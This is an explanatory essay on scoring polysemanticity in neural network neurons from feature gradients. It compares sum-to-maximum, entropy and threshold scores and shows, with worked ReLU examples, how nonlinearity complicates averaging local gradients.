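# Measuring polysemanticity when neurons and feature mappings are nonlinear

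## Neurons, features and a score that is exact in the linear case

An artificial neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a series of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation, which the neurons of the next layer take as one of their inputs. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

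Researchers who want to explain a trained network would like to do so one neuron at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in the networks they studied behave this way, but many don't, and in large language models such neurons seem to be rare. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to just one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) point out that polysemantic neurons are much harder to characterise because a single one can serve several distinct functions in the network.

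The word "feature" in that definition is imprecise. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and deliberately did not commit to one. For measurement, it is enough to treat a feature as a measurable property of the data whose strength ranges from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). In a picture of a handwritten digit, "this pixel is white" is a feature, and so is "there is a circle here", which depends on many pixel features. Whether two features count as unrelated is often a matter of taste. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) starts from one clear case, in which the features are independent random variables that don't interact when the data are generated. We can confidently call a neuron that mixes such features polysemantic, which is a good reason to begin with synthetic data, where the experimenter chooses the features.

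Superposition is a property of a whole layer, while polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This makes some neurons polysemantic, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition.

Polysemanticity also has other causes. Two features can each have their own dimension and still lie at an angle to the neurons, so that each feature sends some input to both neurons. Scherlis and colleagues draw this case and set it aside. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) adds accidents of training and redundant coding under noise. According to another survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in trained models.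 A polysemanticity score doesn't need to distinguish these causes, since it only has to record how many features affect a neuron, and by how much.

### Three networks and one composite function

In *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, Plettscher asks what a polysemanticity score should use when a neuron's derivatives change from one combination of feature values to another. The work is a bachelor's thesis from the FernUniversität in Hagen, advised by David Klindt of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and mainly studies whether removing neurons from a network and retraining it raises or lowers polysemanticity. Plettscher acknowledges inventing several of the definitions for these experiments, as one possible reading of concepts on which the field has no agreement, so one has to judge them by how well they work.

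The setting has three networks:

- The feature model is a synthetic network that defines the truth. Its hidden neurons are the features, and their activations are the feature values. The connections between its layers fix how some features depend on others, and its output is the answer that the trained network should learn to give.
- The encoder, m, maps the feature values to the inputs that the studied network receives. It is one half of an autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze a list of numbers into a shorter list and then to restore the original. Plettscher keeps the squeezing half. In one of the experiments it packs 32 features into 10 inputs.
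- The observed model is the network whose neurons get a score. It receives the encoder's output and learns to predict the feature model's output.

To produce a training example, Plettscher draws a random value for every feature. Each feature is absent with a preset probability and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1. An optimiser then searches for an input that makes the feature model's hidden neurons approximately match those values, and the feature model's output for that input becomes the label. The encoder turns the same feature values into the example's input. The observed model therefore receives only a compressed mixture of the features, but the experimenter knows every value that went into it.

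That knowledge makes the score possible. A feature point f = (f1, f2, …) assigns a value to every feature, and the encoder turns it into the input m(f). A neuron anywhere in the observed model is a function n of that input, where n includes all the computation from the input through the neuron itself. The neuron's activation at the feature point is therefore n(m(f)), and we can examine how it changes when a single feature changes.

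For very small changes, the answer is the partial derivative with respect to the feature, which is the rate at which n(m(f)) changes as that feature changes and all the others stay fixed. A neuron's gradient is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to all features. These derivatives can differ from one feature point to the next, so it is safer to speak of the local gradient at a particular point.

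### When a neuron represents a feature

Plettscher compares two natural readings of "this neuron represents that feature". On the first, the neuron has to be strongly active when the feature is present. On the second, the feature's presence has to change the activation a lot, in either direction. The readings differ when a feature suppresses a neuron. For example, a circle in the image that drives the activation down to 0 changes it a lot but leaves the neuron inactive, so the neuron represents the circle only on the second reading. Plettscher adopts the second reading.

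This choice leads to the formal criterion that a neuron represents feature i if the absolute value of its partial derivative with respect to fi exceeds a threshold θ > 0 at one or more feature points. Requiring only one such point is harmless in a linear network, as the next few lines show, but in a nonlinear network a neuron could meet the criterion because of a single unusual point.

Suppose that the encoder and the observed model are both linear, in the usual loose sense that allows constant terms. Then m(f) = Mf + c, where M is a matrix with one row per input of the observed model and one column per feature, and n(x) = w·x + b. This covers deep networks too, because a chain of linear layers collapses into a single linear function, and w stands for the combined weights. Substituting one into the other gives

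n(m(f)) = w·(Mf) + w·c + b.

The last two terms don't depend on f. In the first term, feature fi appears once, multiplied by w1M1i + w2M2i + …, the dot product of w with the i-th column of M. This dot product is the partial derivative with respect to fi, and it contains no feature values, so it is the same at every feature point.

In the linear case, one evaluation at any feature point gives the whole gradient, and the score doesn't depend on which point is chosen. A neuron that represents a feature at one feature point therefore represents it at all of them. Each derivative also gives the exact effect of larger changes. If it equals 3, taking the feature from absent to fully present raises the activation by exactly 3, whatever the values of the other features.

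Plettscher uses the term "linear scenario" only for experiments in which the feature model is also linear, but the proof doesn't require a linear feature model. The feature model determines which feature points occur and what the right answers are. It is not part of n(m(f)), so these derivatives would stay constant even if the feature model were nonlinear.

### From a gradient to a single number

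With constant derivatives in hand, there is still the step from a list of numbers to a degree of polysemanticity. Plettscher considers three ways to take it:

- Threshold count: choose a threshold and count the absolute derivatives above it.
- Entropy: divide each absolute derivative by their sum, so that they become shares that add up to 1, and compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, −Σ pi ln pi. It is 0 when one feature has everything and largest when all features have equal shares.
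- Sum-to-maximum score: divide the sum of the absolute derivatives by the largest of them. If all derivatives are 0, set the score to 0.

For example, suppose the encoder maps three features to two inputs, and its matrix has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The inputs are then f1 + f3 and f2 + f3. If the neuron weights them by 2 and 1, its activation is 2(f1 + f3) + (f2 + f3) = 2f1 + f2 + 3f3, and its gradient is (2, 1, 3) everywhere. The third feature has the largest derivative because it reaches the neuron through both inputs.

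With a threshold of 1.5, the count is 2. The sum-to-maximum score is (2 + 1 + 3)/3, which is also 2. The shares are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, and their entropy is about 1.01. The exponential of the entropy can be read as a number of features, because k equal shares have an entropy of ln k, whose exponential is k. Here it is about 2.75. So even when the gradient is known exactly, the neuron represents two features or nearly three, depending on the summary.

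Plettscher chooses the sum-to-maximum score for the experiments. The threshold count requires somebody to pick the threshold, and it counts a derivative barely above the threshold as much as a huge one. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would have given a count of 3, and a threshold of 2.5 would have given 1. Entropy can't be read as a number of features. Plettscher suggests rescaling it between the lowest and highest values in the network, but this would make a neuron's score depend on the other neurons. Entropy also fails to distinguish a neuron that represents one feature from a neuron that represents none. The sum-to-maximum score has no parameter to set and can be read as a number of features. For example, two equal derivatives with zeros elsewhere give a score of exactly 2.

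The case against the threshold count seems sound to me-free scrutiny of the numbers below; the case against entropy is weaker.

[Correction: the previous sentence is garbled. It should read: "The case against the threshold count is sound, but the case against entropy is weaker."]

The exponential of the entropy gives the readable count that Plettscher finds missing. Bereska and colleagues use it this way for a whole layer rather than a single neuron. They compute the shares from the activations of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activity into many rarely active components) and call the result the number of effective features. Entropy needs a convention for neurons that represent nothing, because their shares would be 0/0. The sum-to-maximum score needs the same convention, and setting the exponential to 0 for these neurons would separate them from the others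 just as well.

| Gradient | Derivatives above 1.5 | Exponential of entropy | Sum-to-maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 2.75 | 2 |
| (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 2.83 | 2 |
| (4, 2, 6) | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |

Three neurons in the table, with gradients (3, 3, 0), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1.5, 1.5), have the same sum-to-maximum score of 2. This score equals the number of features that affect the neuron only for (3, 3, 0). For the other two, it means only that the derivatives sum to twice the largest one.

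The exponential of entropy is more sensitive to small derivatives than the sum-to-maximum score, which can be a drawback. Most people would call a neuron with one derivative of 1 and 31 derivatives of 0.05 nearly monosemantic. Its sum-to-maximum score is 2.55, but the exponential of its entropy is almost 16. Trained weights are hardly ever exactly 0, so this sensitivity is a practical argument for Plettscher's choice, perhaps a better one than those in the thesis.

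The two scores belong to the family of Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species while discounting rare ones. Order 0 counts every non-zero share, order 1 is the exponential of the entropy, and as the order grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which is the sum-to-maximum score. For the gradient (2, 1, 3), these values are 3, 2.75 and 2. The choice of score depends on how heavily one wants to discount weak features, which can't be determined by calculus.

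The last row of the table, (4, 2, 6), is the example neuron with its weights doubled. Doubling them raises the threshold count but leaves the other scores unchanged. This scale invariance is convenient for comparing neurons, but it fits poorly with Plettscher's own criterion. A neuron with the gradient (0.001, 0.001, 0.001) has a sum-to-maximum score of 3, although it represents nothing for any reasonable θ. Setting the score to 0 when all the derivatives are exactly 0 does not fix this case.

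These scores also don't account for whether the features are unrelated, even though the definition of polysemanticity requires them to be. If the feature model makes one feature depend on another, a neuron that responds to both gets the same score as a neuron that responds to two independent features.

### Relatives of the score

The sum-to-maximum score adapts a measure from Jermyn and colleagues, who use activations instead of derivatives. They switch on one feature at a time at full strength, record the neuron's activation, and divide the largest activation by the sum of the positive ones. A neuron that fires for a single feature gets 1, and lower values mean more mixing. In the example, the activations are 2, 1 and 3, so the measure is 3/6. Its reciprocal is 2, the same as the sum-to-maximum score.

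The two measures differ when a feature suppresses the neuron. With weights 2 and −1, the gradient becomes (2, −1, 1). The sum-to-maximum score is 4/2 = 2, but the reciprocal of Jermyn and colleagues' measure is 3/2, because their measure leaves the negative response out of the sum. For nonlinear networks, Plettscher applies the sum-to-maximum formula to values from integrated gradients, a method that averages derivatives along a path between two feature points.

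A score per neuron also doesn't show how many features the network represents in total. Plettscher compares a model that represents 3 features with one that represents 100, where both average two features per neuron. To tell them apart, the thesis adds up each feature's shares over all neurons, caps the total at 1, and averages over the features. If three neurons each represent two of six features, with no overlap, the result is 0.5.

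Feature capacity, the measure of Scherlis and colleagues, starts from the features and asks what fraction of a dimension each one gets. They compute it from a layer's weight matrix W. If Wi is the column of weights that belongs to feature i, its capacity is

Ci = (Wi·Wi)² / Σj (Wi·Wj)²,

or 0 if the column is all zeros. The numerator grows with the size of the feature's own column, and the denominator also grows with its overlap with the others. A feature whose column is perpendicular to all the rest has capacity 1. The capacities of all features together can't exceed the number of dimensions.

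The formula assumes that every feature has its own input dimension, and so its own column. The inputs of Plettscher's observed model are already mixtures of features, so the assumption fails unless one counts the encoder as the first layer. In the example, counting the encoder gives the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with capacities of 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3. They add up to 5/3, within the limit of 2. These capacities describe how the three features share the two inputs, and they don't depend on the neuron's weights. A ReLU after the matrix wouldn't change them either, because the formula uses only the weights before it. Capacity therefore has the same value at every feature point even in a network with ReLUs, but it doesn't measure how the ReLU affects a neuron's response.

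## What changes when one of the mappings is nonlinear

When every mapping is linear, the feature values drop out of the derivatives of n(m(f)), so every feature point gives the same gradient. In Plettscher's nonlinear experiments, the hidden layers of all three networks use ReLU, and the derivatives can differ from one feature point to the next. The chain rule shows where the feature values come in. If xk = mk(f) is the k-th input of the observed model, the neuron's partial derivative with respect to feature i is

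∂n(m(f))/∂fi = Σk (∂n/∂xk at m(f)) × (∂mk/∂fi at f).

Each term of the sum multiplies the rate at which one input changes with the feature by the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with that input. The first rate, ∂mk/∂fi, can vary with the feature point if the encoder is nonlinear. The second, ∂n/∂xk, can vary if any function between the observed model's inputs and the neuron's activation is nonlinear, including the neuron's own activation function. With a linear encoder, ∂mk/∂fi is the constant matrix entry Mki, but the gradient may still vary because we evaluate ∂n/∂xk at m(f).

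A nonlinear component allows the derivatives to vary but doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, if the input of a ReLU is positive at every feature point, the ReLU returns its input unchanged and the derivatives stay constant.

### Gates in ReLU networks

The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative, so in a derivative it acts as a gate. *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) writes each layer's gates as a diagonal matrix, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The network is then a product of weight matrices and gate matrices.

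The same notation works for n(m(f)). Consider a neuron in the second hidden layer of the observed model, with incoming weights w, and let W hold the weights of the first hidden layer. Plettscher's encoder has one hidden layer, with weights A leading into it and B leading out of it. The neuron's gradient, written as a row, is

g(f) · wᵀ D(f) W B E(f) A.

E(f) holds the gates of the encoder's hidden layer, D(f) holds those of the observed model's first hidden layer, and g(f) is the neuron's gate, which is either 0 or 1. The biases don't appear in the product, but they affect which gates are open. The weights are fixed after training, so the gradient changes only where a gate opens or closes.

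The neuron's own gate multiplies the whole gradient, so it can set the score to 0 but can't change the proportions between the features. The gates in D(f) and E(f) can change those proportions, because each of them removes some of the routes from the features to the neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) describes an inactive neuron as acting as if its row of weights were zero.

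The example neuron from the linear case, with the gradient (2, 1, 3) and a score of 2, shows both effects. Adding a ReLU and a bias of −3 makes its activation ReLU(2f1 + f2 + 3f3 − 3). Where the sum inside the ReLU is positive, the gradient is still (2, 1, 3) and the score is 2. Where the sum is negative, the gradient is (0, 0, 0) and the score is 0. If instead the neuron stays linear and the encoder gets a hidden layer that leaves f1 and f2 unchanged but turns f3 into ReLU(f3 − 1/2), the activation becomes 2f1 + f2 + 3·ReLU(f3 − 1/2). The gradient is then (2, 1, 0) and the score 1.5 for f3 below 1/2, and the gradient is (2, 1, 3) and the score 2 for f3 above 1/2.

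If the encoder is linear, a neuron in the first hidden layer has no gate before its own, so all its non-zero gradients are multiples of one another and have the same score. The score is then nearly as well defined as in the linear case. This simplification doesn't apply to Plettscher's nonlinear experiments. In the one with 32 features and 10 inputs, the encoder has 16 hidden neurons and the observed model's first hidden layer has 128, so 144 gates come before each neuron of the second hidden layer.

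Smooth activation functions replace the gates with slopes that change gradually. For softplus, ln(1 + e^z), the slope is strictly between 0 and 1. The chain rule is the same, but the gradient can vary everywhere instead of only where a gate switches.

### Why the feature model is different

The feature model affects the score only indirectly because it isn't part of n(m(f)). Its outputs are the training targets, so they influence the trained weights. It can also limit which feature points occur by making some features depend on others.

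Suppose a feature model always sets f2 to the square of f1. Since both lie between 0 and 1, f2 never exceeds f1, and a neuron that computes the larger of the two always has the activation f1. This neuron is nonlinear, but it can't be distinguished from a linear one at the feature points that occur. A linear feature model with f2 = f1/2 would have the same effect, so the effect comes from the dependence between the features. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) makes a related distinction in statistics, pointing out that two variables can be correlated without interacting in their effect on an outcome, and vice versa.

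### Three neurons with two features

Two features are enough to show what can go wrong with the score. Let both lie between 0 and 1, and let all points of this unit square be equally likely. The examples are

- the max neuron, max(f1, f2);
- the AND neuron, ReLU(f1 + f2 − 1), which is active only when the two features together exceed 1;
- the V neuron, |f1 − 1/2| + f2/2, whose activation falls and then rises again as f1 grows.

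Small ReLU networks can compute all of these functions. For instance, the max neuron equals f1 + ReLU(f2 − f1), and an absolute value |z| equals ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

Black and colleagues describe a ReLU as the maximum of two affine functions (linear functions plus a constant). The gradient of a maximum is the gradient of whichever function is larger at that point. The max neuron has the gradient (1, 0) where f1 is larger and (0, 1) where f2 is larger. The AND neuron is the maximum of 0 and f1 + f2 − 1, so its gradient is (0, 0) where f1 + f2 is below 1 and (1, 1) where it is above 1. In the V neuron, |f1 − 1/2| is the maximum of 1/2 − f1 and f1 − 1/2, so the gradient is (−1, 1/2) where f1 is below 1/2 and (1, 1/2) where it is above 1/2.

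| Neuron | Local gradients | Local scores | Mean local score | Average gradient | Score of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 2 |
| AND | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 0 or 2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 2 |
| V | (−1, 1/2) or (1, 1/2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0, 1/2) | 1 |

The max neuron has a score of 1 wherever its gradient exists, because at each such point only one feature affects the neuron under small changes. A score of 1 would normally mean that the neuron is monosemantic, but the feature that affects it is f1 on one half of the square and f2 on the other. Scoring the average gradient instead gives 2, which is also correct, because the two features matter equally over the whole square.

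The second number better matches Plettscher's criterion for when a neuron represents a feature, because the derivatives may exceed the threshold θ at different points for different features. With θ = 0.4, for example, the max neuron represents both features, although its two derivatives are never both non-zero at the same feature point.

The order of averaging and scoring matters because the score divides by the largest derivative, which can belong to different features at different points. Averaging the gradients first raises the max neuron's score from 1 to 2 and lowers the V neuron's from 1.5 to 1.

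The AND neuron's mean local score is 1, although its local score isn't 1 at any point. Its entries in the last three columns are also identical to the max neuron's, so these averages can't distinguish a neuron that responds to either feature alone from one that needs both.

In the V neuron, the positive and negative slopes along f1 cancel because, for any value of f2, the activation is the same at f1 = 0 and f1 = 1. The average gradient, (0, 1/2), assigns no influence to f1, although the derivative with respect to f1 is twice as large in absolute value as the derivative with respect to f2 at nearly every point. Averaging absolute derivatives would avoid the cancellation, but it would not change the results for the max and AND neurons, whose derivatives are never negative.

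### Points where the derivative doesn't exist

Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, even if their weights differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes this as an important advantage of gradients. For example, we can build the max neuron as f1 + ReLU(f2 − f1) or as f2 + ReLU(f1 − f2), and both versions have the same gradient wherever f1 and f2 differ.

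Where f1 = f2, however, the input of the ReLU is 0 and its slope is undefined, so software needs a convention. The literature has more than one. *Generalization Error Bounds* treats a gate as closed at 0, while *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) treats it as open. With closed gates, the first version of the max neuron has the gradient (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1).

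Points where two features are equal are usually ignored, since a random point in the square is almost never one of them. Ignoring them isn't safe when features are sparse. In Plettscher's experiment with 32 features, each feature is absent, and so exactly 0, with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. If f1 and f2 are each absent independently with a probability of 0.7, both are 0 at 49% of the feature points. Which feature gets the credit at almost half of the points then depends on how the network is constructed.

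### A zero derivative does not mean independence

At the feature point (0.2, 0.3), the AND neuron has gradient (0, 0), so its score is 0. Yet raising f1 to 1 would raise the activation from 0 to 0.3. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives almost the same example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2). At the origin its gradient is (0, 0), but moving x1 to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1.

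That step depends on x1 being able to exceed 2. If both features have to stay between 0 and 1, their sum never exceeds 2, so this neuron would be inactive at every feature point and independent of both features. Its gradient at the origin is the same as the AND neuron's, so finding out whether a zero derivative hides an influence requires looking at other feature points and knowing which of them are possible.

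A neuron's output can also become flat after the neuron has responded. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, even though the output is 1 only because of x. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) discusses the same function under the name "saturation".

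Smooth activation functions don't remove the difficulty. Pramanik and colleagues note that softplus can have a slope close to 0 far below its threshold even though a larger step would change its value considerably. Suppose we replace the ReLU in the AND neuron with a sharpened softplus, ln(1 + e^(20z))/20, where z = f1 + f2 − 1. The activation changes by less than 0.035 at every feature point. At (0.2, 0.3), both derivatives are now about 0.000045 instead of 0. Because they are equal and the sum-to-maximum score ignores their size, the score rises from 0 to 2 there. The smooth neuron has a score of 2 everywhere, while the original has a mean local score of 1. The score therefore needs at least a minimum size for the derivatives it counts.

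### Linear, additive and interacting neurons

How much a single score can still mean depends on the form of n(m(f)):

- It is linear if n(m(f)) = a1f1 + a2f2 + … + c. All the derivatives are constant.
- It is additive if n(m(f)) = h1(f1) + h2(f2) + … + c, where each h is a function of a single feature. The derivative with respect to fi can vary, but only with fi itself. Linear functions are the simplest additive ones.
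- It is interacting if no such sum exists. At least one derivative then also depends on another feature.

*Function Trees* (2024) uses a similar definition, in which two variables interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For smooth functions, the mixed second derivative ∂²n(m(f))/∂fi∂fj tests for this, because it measures how fast the derivative with respect to fi changes with fj. It is 0 everywhere if the two features don't interact and non-zero somewhere if they do. For example, it is 0 for f1² + f2² and 1 for f1f2.

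This test fails for ReLU networks. The max neuron has a constant gradient on either side of the line f1 = f2, so its second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist. The AND neuron's second derivatives are also 0 wherever they exist. Applied mechanically, the test would classify both neurons as additive.

A version with finite steps solves this problem. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses two values for each feature, a and a′ for the first and b and b′ for the second, and computes

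n(a, b) − n(a, b′) − n(a′, b) + n(a′, b′),

where n(a, b) is short for the neuron's activation at that feature point. The result is non-zero exactly when no sum of separate functions fits all four points. With a = b = 1 and a′ = b′ = 0, the max neuron gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and the AND neuron gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so both are interacting. The V neuron gives 1 − 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0, as it must, since its formula is already a sum of separate functions.

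A result of 0 applies only to the four points used. For example, the AND neuron also gives 0 with the values 0 and 0.4, because it is inactive at all four points. With more than two features, one also has to repeat the calculation for different values of the others. The 2020 paper counts a pair as interacting if any of these values produces a non-zero result.

The max and AND neurons have interactions of opposite sign because the max neuron computes a logical OR when each feature is either 0 or 1, and OR equals f1 + f2 − AND. The two neurons therefore differ only in the features' separate effects and in the sign of the interaction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) describes both AND and OR as a weighted exclusive-or, modified by the separate effects of the variables.

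### What a score can still mean

The choice of attribution method can affect the result for a nonlinear neuron, but hardly matters for a linear one. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), any method that divides a sufficiently smooth model's output among its inputs and satisfies three common axioms (completeness, sensitivity and linearity) gives each input its value times the output's derivative with respect to it, plus a remainder. The remainder is 0 for linear models, so all such methods agree on them, but they can disagree on nonlinear models.

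An additive neuron has a separate curve for each feature, so one can summarise each curve without fixing the values of the other features, but one still has to choose the summary. In the V neuron, the curves are |f1 − 1/2| and f2/2. Their average slopes are 0 and 1/2, which gives a score of 1. Their average absolute slopes are 1 and 1/2, which gives 1.5. The difference between the highest and lowest values is 1/2 for both curves, which gives 2. Each score has a clear meaning, but scores based on different summaries shouldn't be compared with each other.

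Local scores aren't this simple even for additive neurons, because each score combines all the derivatives. For example, the function f1² + f2² has the gradient (2f1, 2f2). Its score is 2 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1.1 at (1, 0.1), although neither derivative depends on the other feature.

An interacting neuron has no separate curve for each feature, because the influence of one feature depends on the values of the others. Sometimes this matters little. The AND neuron is interacting, but its only nonlinearity is its own gate, so its score is 2 wherever it is active. The max neuron is harder to score, as is its counterpart min(x1, x2), which Sundararajan and colleagues use to compare two methods of dividing credit. As the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output of min rises from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, credits the whole increase to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all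 along the straight path. The Shapley–Shubik method averages over the orders in which the inputs can be changed one at a time, and credits 1/2 to each. The sum-to-maximum score would be 1 with the first method and 2 with the second. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective, which seems right.

Such scores may still be useful for comparing neurons, even if they don't count features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) takes this position for real models, where the true features are unknown. It observes that judgements of monosemanticity depend on the input distribution, the evaluation procedure and how finely one distinguishes meanings. It looks for trends across groups of neurons as models grow, rather than treating the term as a fixed formal definition. This seems a sensible use of an imperfect measure, provided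 that the comparison doesn't reverse under another reasonable procedure. It does reverse for the example neurons, since the V neuron is more polysemantic than the max neuron by mean local score (1.5 against 1) but less polysemantic by the score of the average gradient (1 against 2).

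## Average the local gradients over many feature points

If a single feature point can't represent a nonlinear neuron, the obvious remedy is to draw many at random, compute the neuron's gradient at each, and combine the gradients into one value per feature. Plettscher lists this option, using either the mean or the maximum, but considers integrated gradients clearer. The option deserves more consideration, since Plettscher runs no experiment with random points.

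Averaging local gradients is attractive mainly because the points can come from the data. In the nonlinear experiment with 32 features, Plettscher's integrated gradients follow 32 straight paths, and on each path all features but one stay at 0. If every feature is present with a probability of 0.3, examples have 9.6 features present on average, and only about one in 6,000 has fewer than two. The paths therefore consist almost entirely of points that rarely occur in the observed model's data.

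Averaging over many points matters most for neurons that respond to combinations of features. The AND neuron is inactive along both paths, so both features get a value of 0 and the neuron scores 0. Half of the random points in the unit square have the gradient (1, 1), so the average gradient gives a score of 2.

Sampling also takes little compute. Automatic differentiation, the technique that software uses to train networks, computes all of a neuron's partial derivatives at one feature point in a single backward pass through the observed model and the encoder. With 32 features and 50 steps per path, integrated gradients take 1,600 gradient evaluations per neuron. The same number of evaluations would give the local gradients at 1,600 random feature points.

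Derivatives can be useful even when the goal is to estimate a different measure. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (2021) uses a computer model's partial derivatives to fit an approximation of the model that takes little compute to run. In two numerical examples, this method estimated the inputs' importance with less bias and variance than a standard expansion did.

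### The steps and the choices in them

The procedure for one neuron is:

1. Draw N feature points. The choice of distribution affects every later number, but the training examples are a natural source because their feature values are known.
2. At each point, compute the derivatives of n(m(f)) with respect to the features. The backward pass has to continue through the encoder, since stopping at the observed model's inputs would give derivatives with respect to mixtures of features.
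3. Keep the signs of the derivatives, take absolute values, or square them.
4. For each feature, take the mean or the maximum over the N points. After squaring, also take the square root of the mean.
5. Compute the sum-to-maximum score of the resulting values.

One can also swap the last two steps by scoring each local gradient first and then averaging the scores.

The table shows the results for the example neurons when all points of the unit square are equally likely. The three examples don't distinguish between all the variants, so the last column adds a neuron with three features, f1 + ReLU(f2 + f3 − 1). Its gradient is (1, 0, 0) at half the points in the unit cube and (1, 1, 1) at the other half.

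| Value per feature, or order of steps | Max | AND | V | f1 + ReLU(f2 + f3 − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed derivative | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean absolute derivative | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Root mean square derivative | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.41 |
| Largest absolute derivative | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mean of all local scores | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mean of non-zero local scores | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

If a feature is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others, the signed mean of its derivative exactly equals the average change in activation when the feature goes from 0 to 1. For f1 in the V neuron, this change is 0. Taking absolute values prevents the slopes from cancelling and better fits Plettscher's criterion, which counts effects in either direction.

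The same problem occurs in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs affect its output. *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) warns that the effects of small steps in an input can have opposite signs and cancel, which may lead to a wrong conclusion about the input's importance.

Squaring also avoids the cancellation, but without the square root it would change the score even for linear neurons. The gradient (2, 1, 3) would become (4, 1, 9), and its score would fall from 2 to 1.56. Taking the root restores the exact linear result. The root mean square gives more weight than the mean absolute derivative to a slope that is steep at few points, and the maximum gives it full weight. The neuron in the last column therefore scores 2 with the mean absolute derivative, 2.41 with the root mean square and 3 with the maximum.

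Averaging the gradients before scoring measures how many features matter over the whole sample, while averaging the local scores measures how many matter at a typical point. Points with a zero gradient score 0, which lowers the second measure. The AND neuron's mean local score is 1 because it scores 2 at half the points and 0 at the rest, and the mean would be lower if the neuron were active less often. Leaving out the zero gradients gives 2 for the AND neuron and 1 for the max neuron, which matches how they work.

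It therefore seems worth computing both the score from the mean absolute derivatives and the mean non-zero local score. The max neuron gets 2 and 1, and the AND neuron gets 2 and 2. The linear neuron f1 + f2 also gets 2 and 2, so the two numbers together don't show whether features interact.

### Squared derivatives and the matrix behind them

Sensitivity analysts have a name for the mean squared derivative. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, define the measure for each input of a model with independent inputs. For a neuron and its features, it is

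νi = E[(∂n/∂fi)²],

where n is short for n(m(f)) and E denotes the average over the distribution of feature points. To estimate it, one averages the squared derivatives over a random sample. The measure extends an older screening method by Morris, which averages the effects of finite steps. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes its use as a low-cost way to find unimportant inputs, based on an inequality that limits an input's contribution to the variance of the output by a multiple of νi.

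Finding unimportant inputs is easier than scoring polysemanticity, which also requires the right proportions. Lamboni and colleagues tested a function with 20 inputs, of which only the first ten had a real influence. All ten got values of νi above 1,300, while the eleventh to fourteenth stayed below 43. But the third input's value was 14 times as large as the ninth's, although the third was involved in slightly less of the output's variance (16.5% against 19.2%). The two inputs had different distributions, so features that all lie between 0 and 1 may behave better. Still, separating relevant from irrelevant features well doesn't guarantee a meaningful sum-to-maximum score.

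The measure also discards all information about which derivatives are large together. The average gradient outer product keeps some of it. At each feature point, one multiplies every partial derivative by every other one, and then one averages the products over the points. The result is a matrix G with the entries

Gij = E[(∂n/∂fi) × (∂n/∂fj)].

When j = i, the product is the square of a single derivative, so Gii = E[(∂n/∂fi)²] = νi. The diagonal of a neuron's average gradient outer product therefore contains its derivative-based sensitivity measures. For a function with several outputs, such as a whole layer, the matrix is the sum of the outputs' matrices, so each diagonal entry is the sum of the outputs' measures for that feature.

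On the unit square, the example neurons have these matrices:

| Neuron | First row of G | Second row of G |
|---|---|---|
| Max | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |
| AND | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| V | (1, 0) | (0, 1/4) |

The max and AND neurons have the same average gradient and the same diagonal entries, but different off-diagonal entries. The max neuron's two derivatives are never non-zero at the same point, so their product is always 0, while the AND neuron's two derivatives are always equal.

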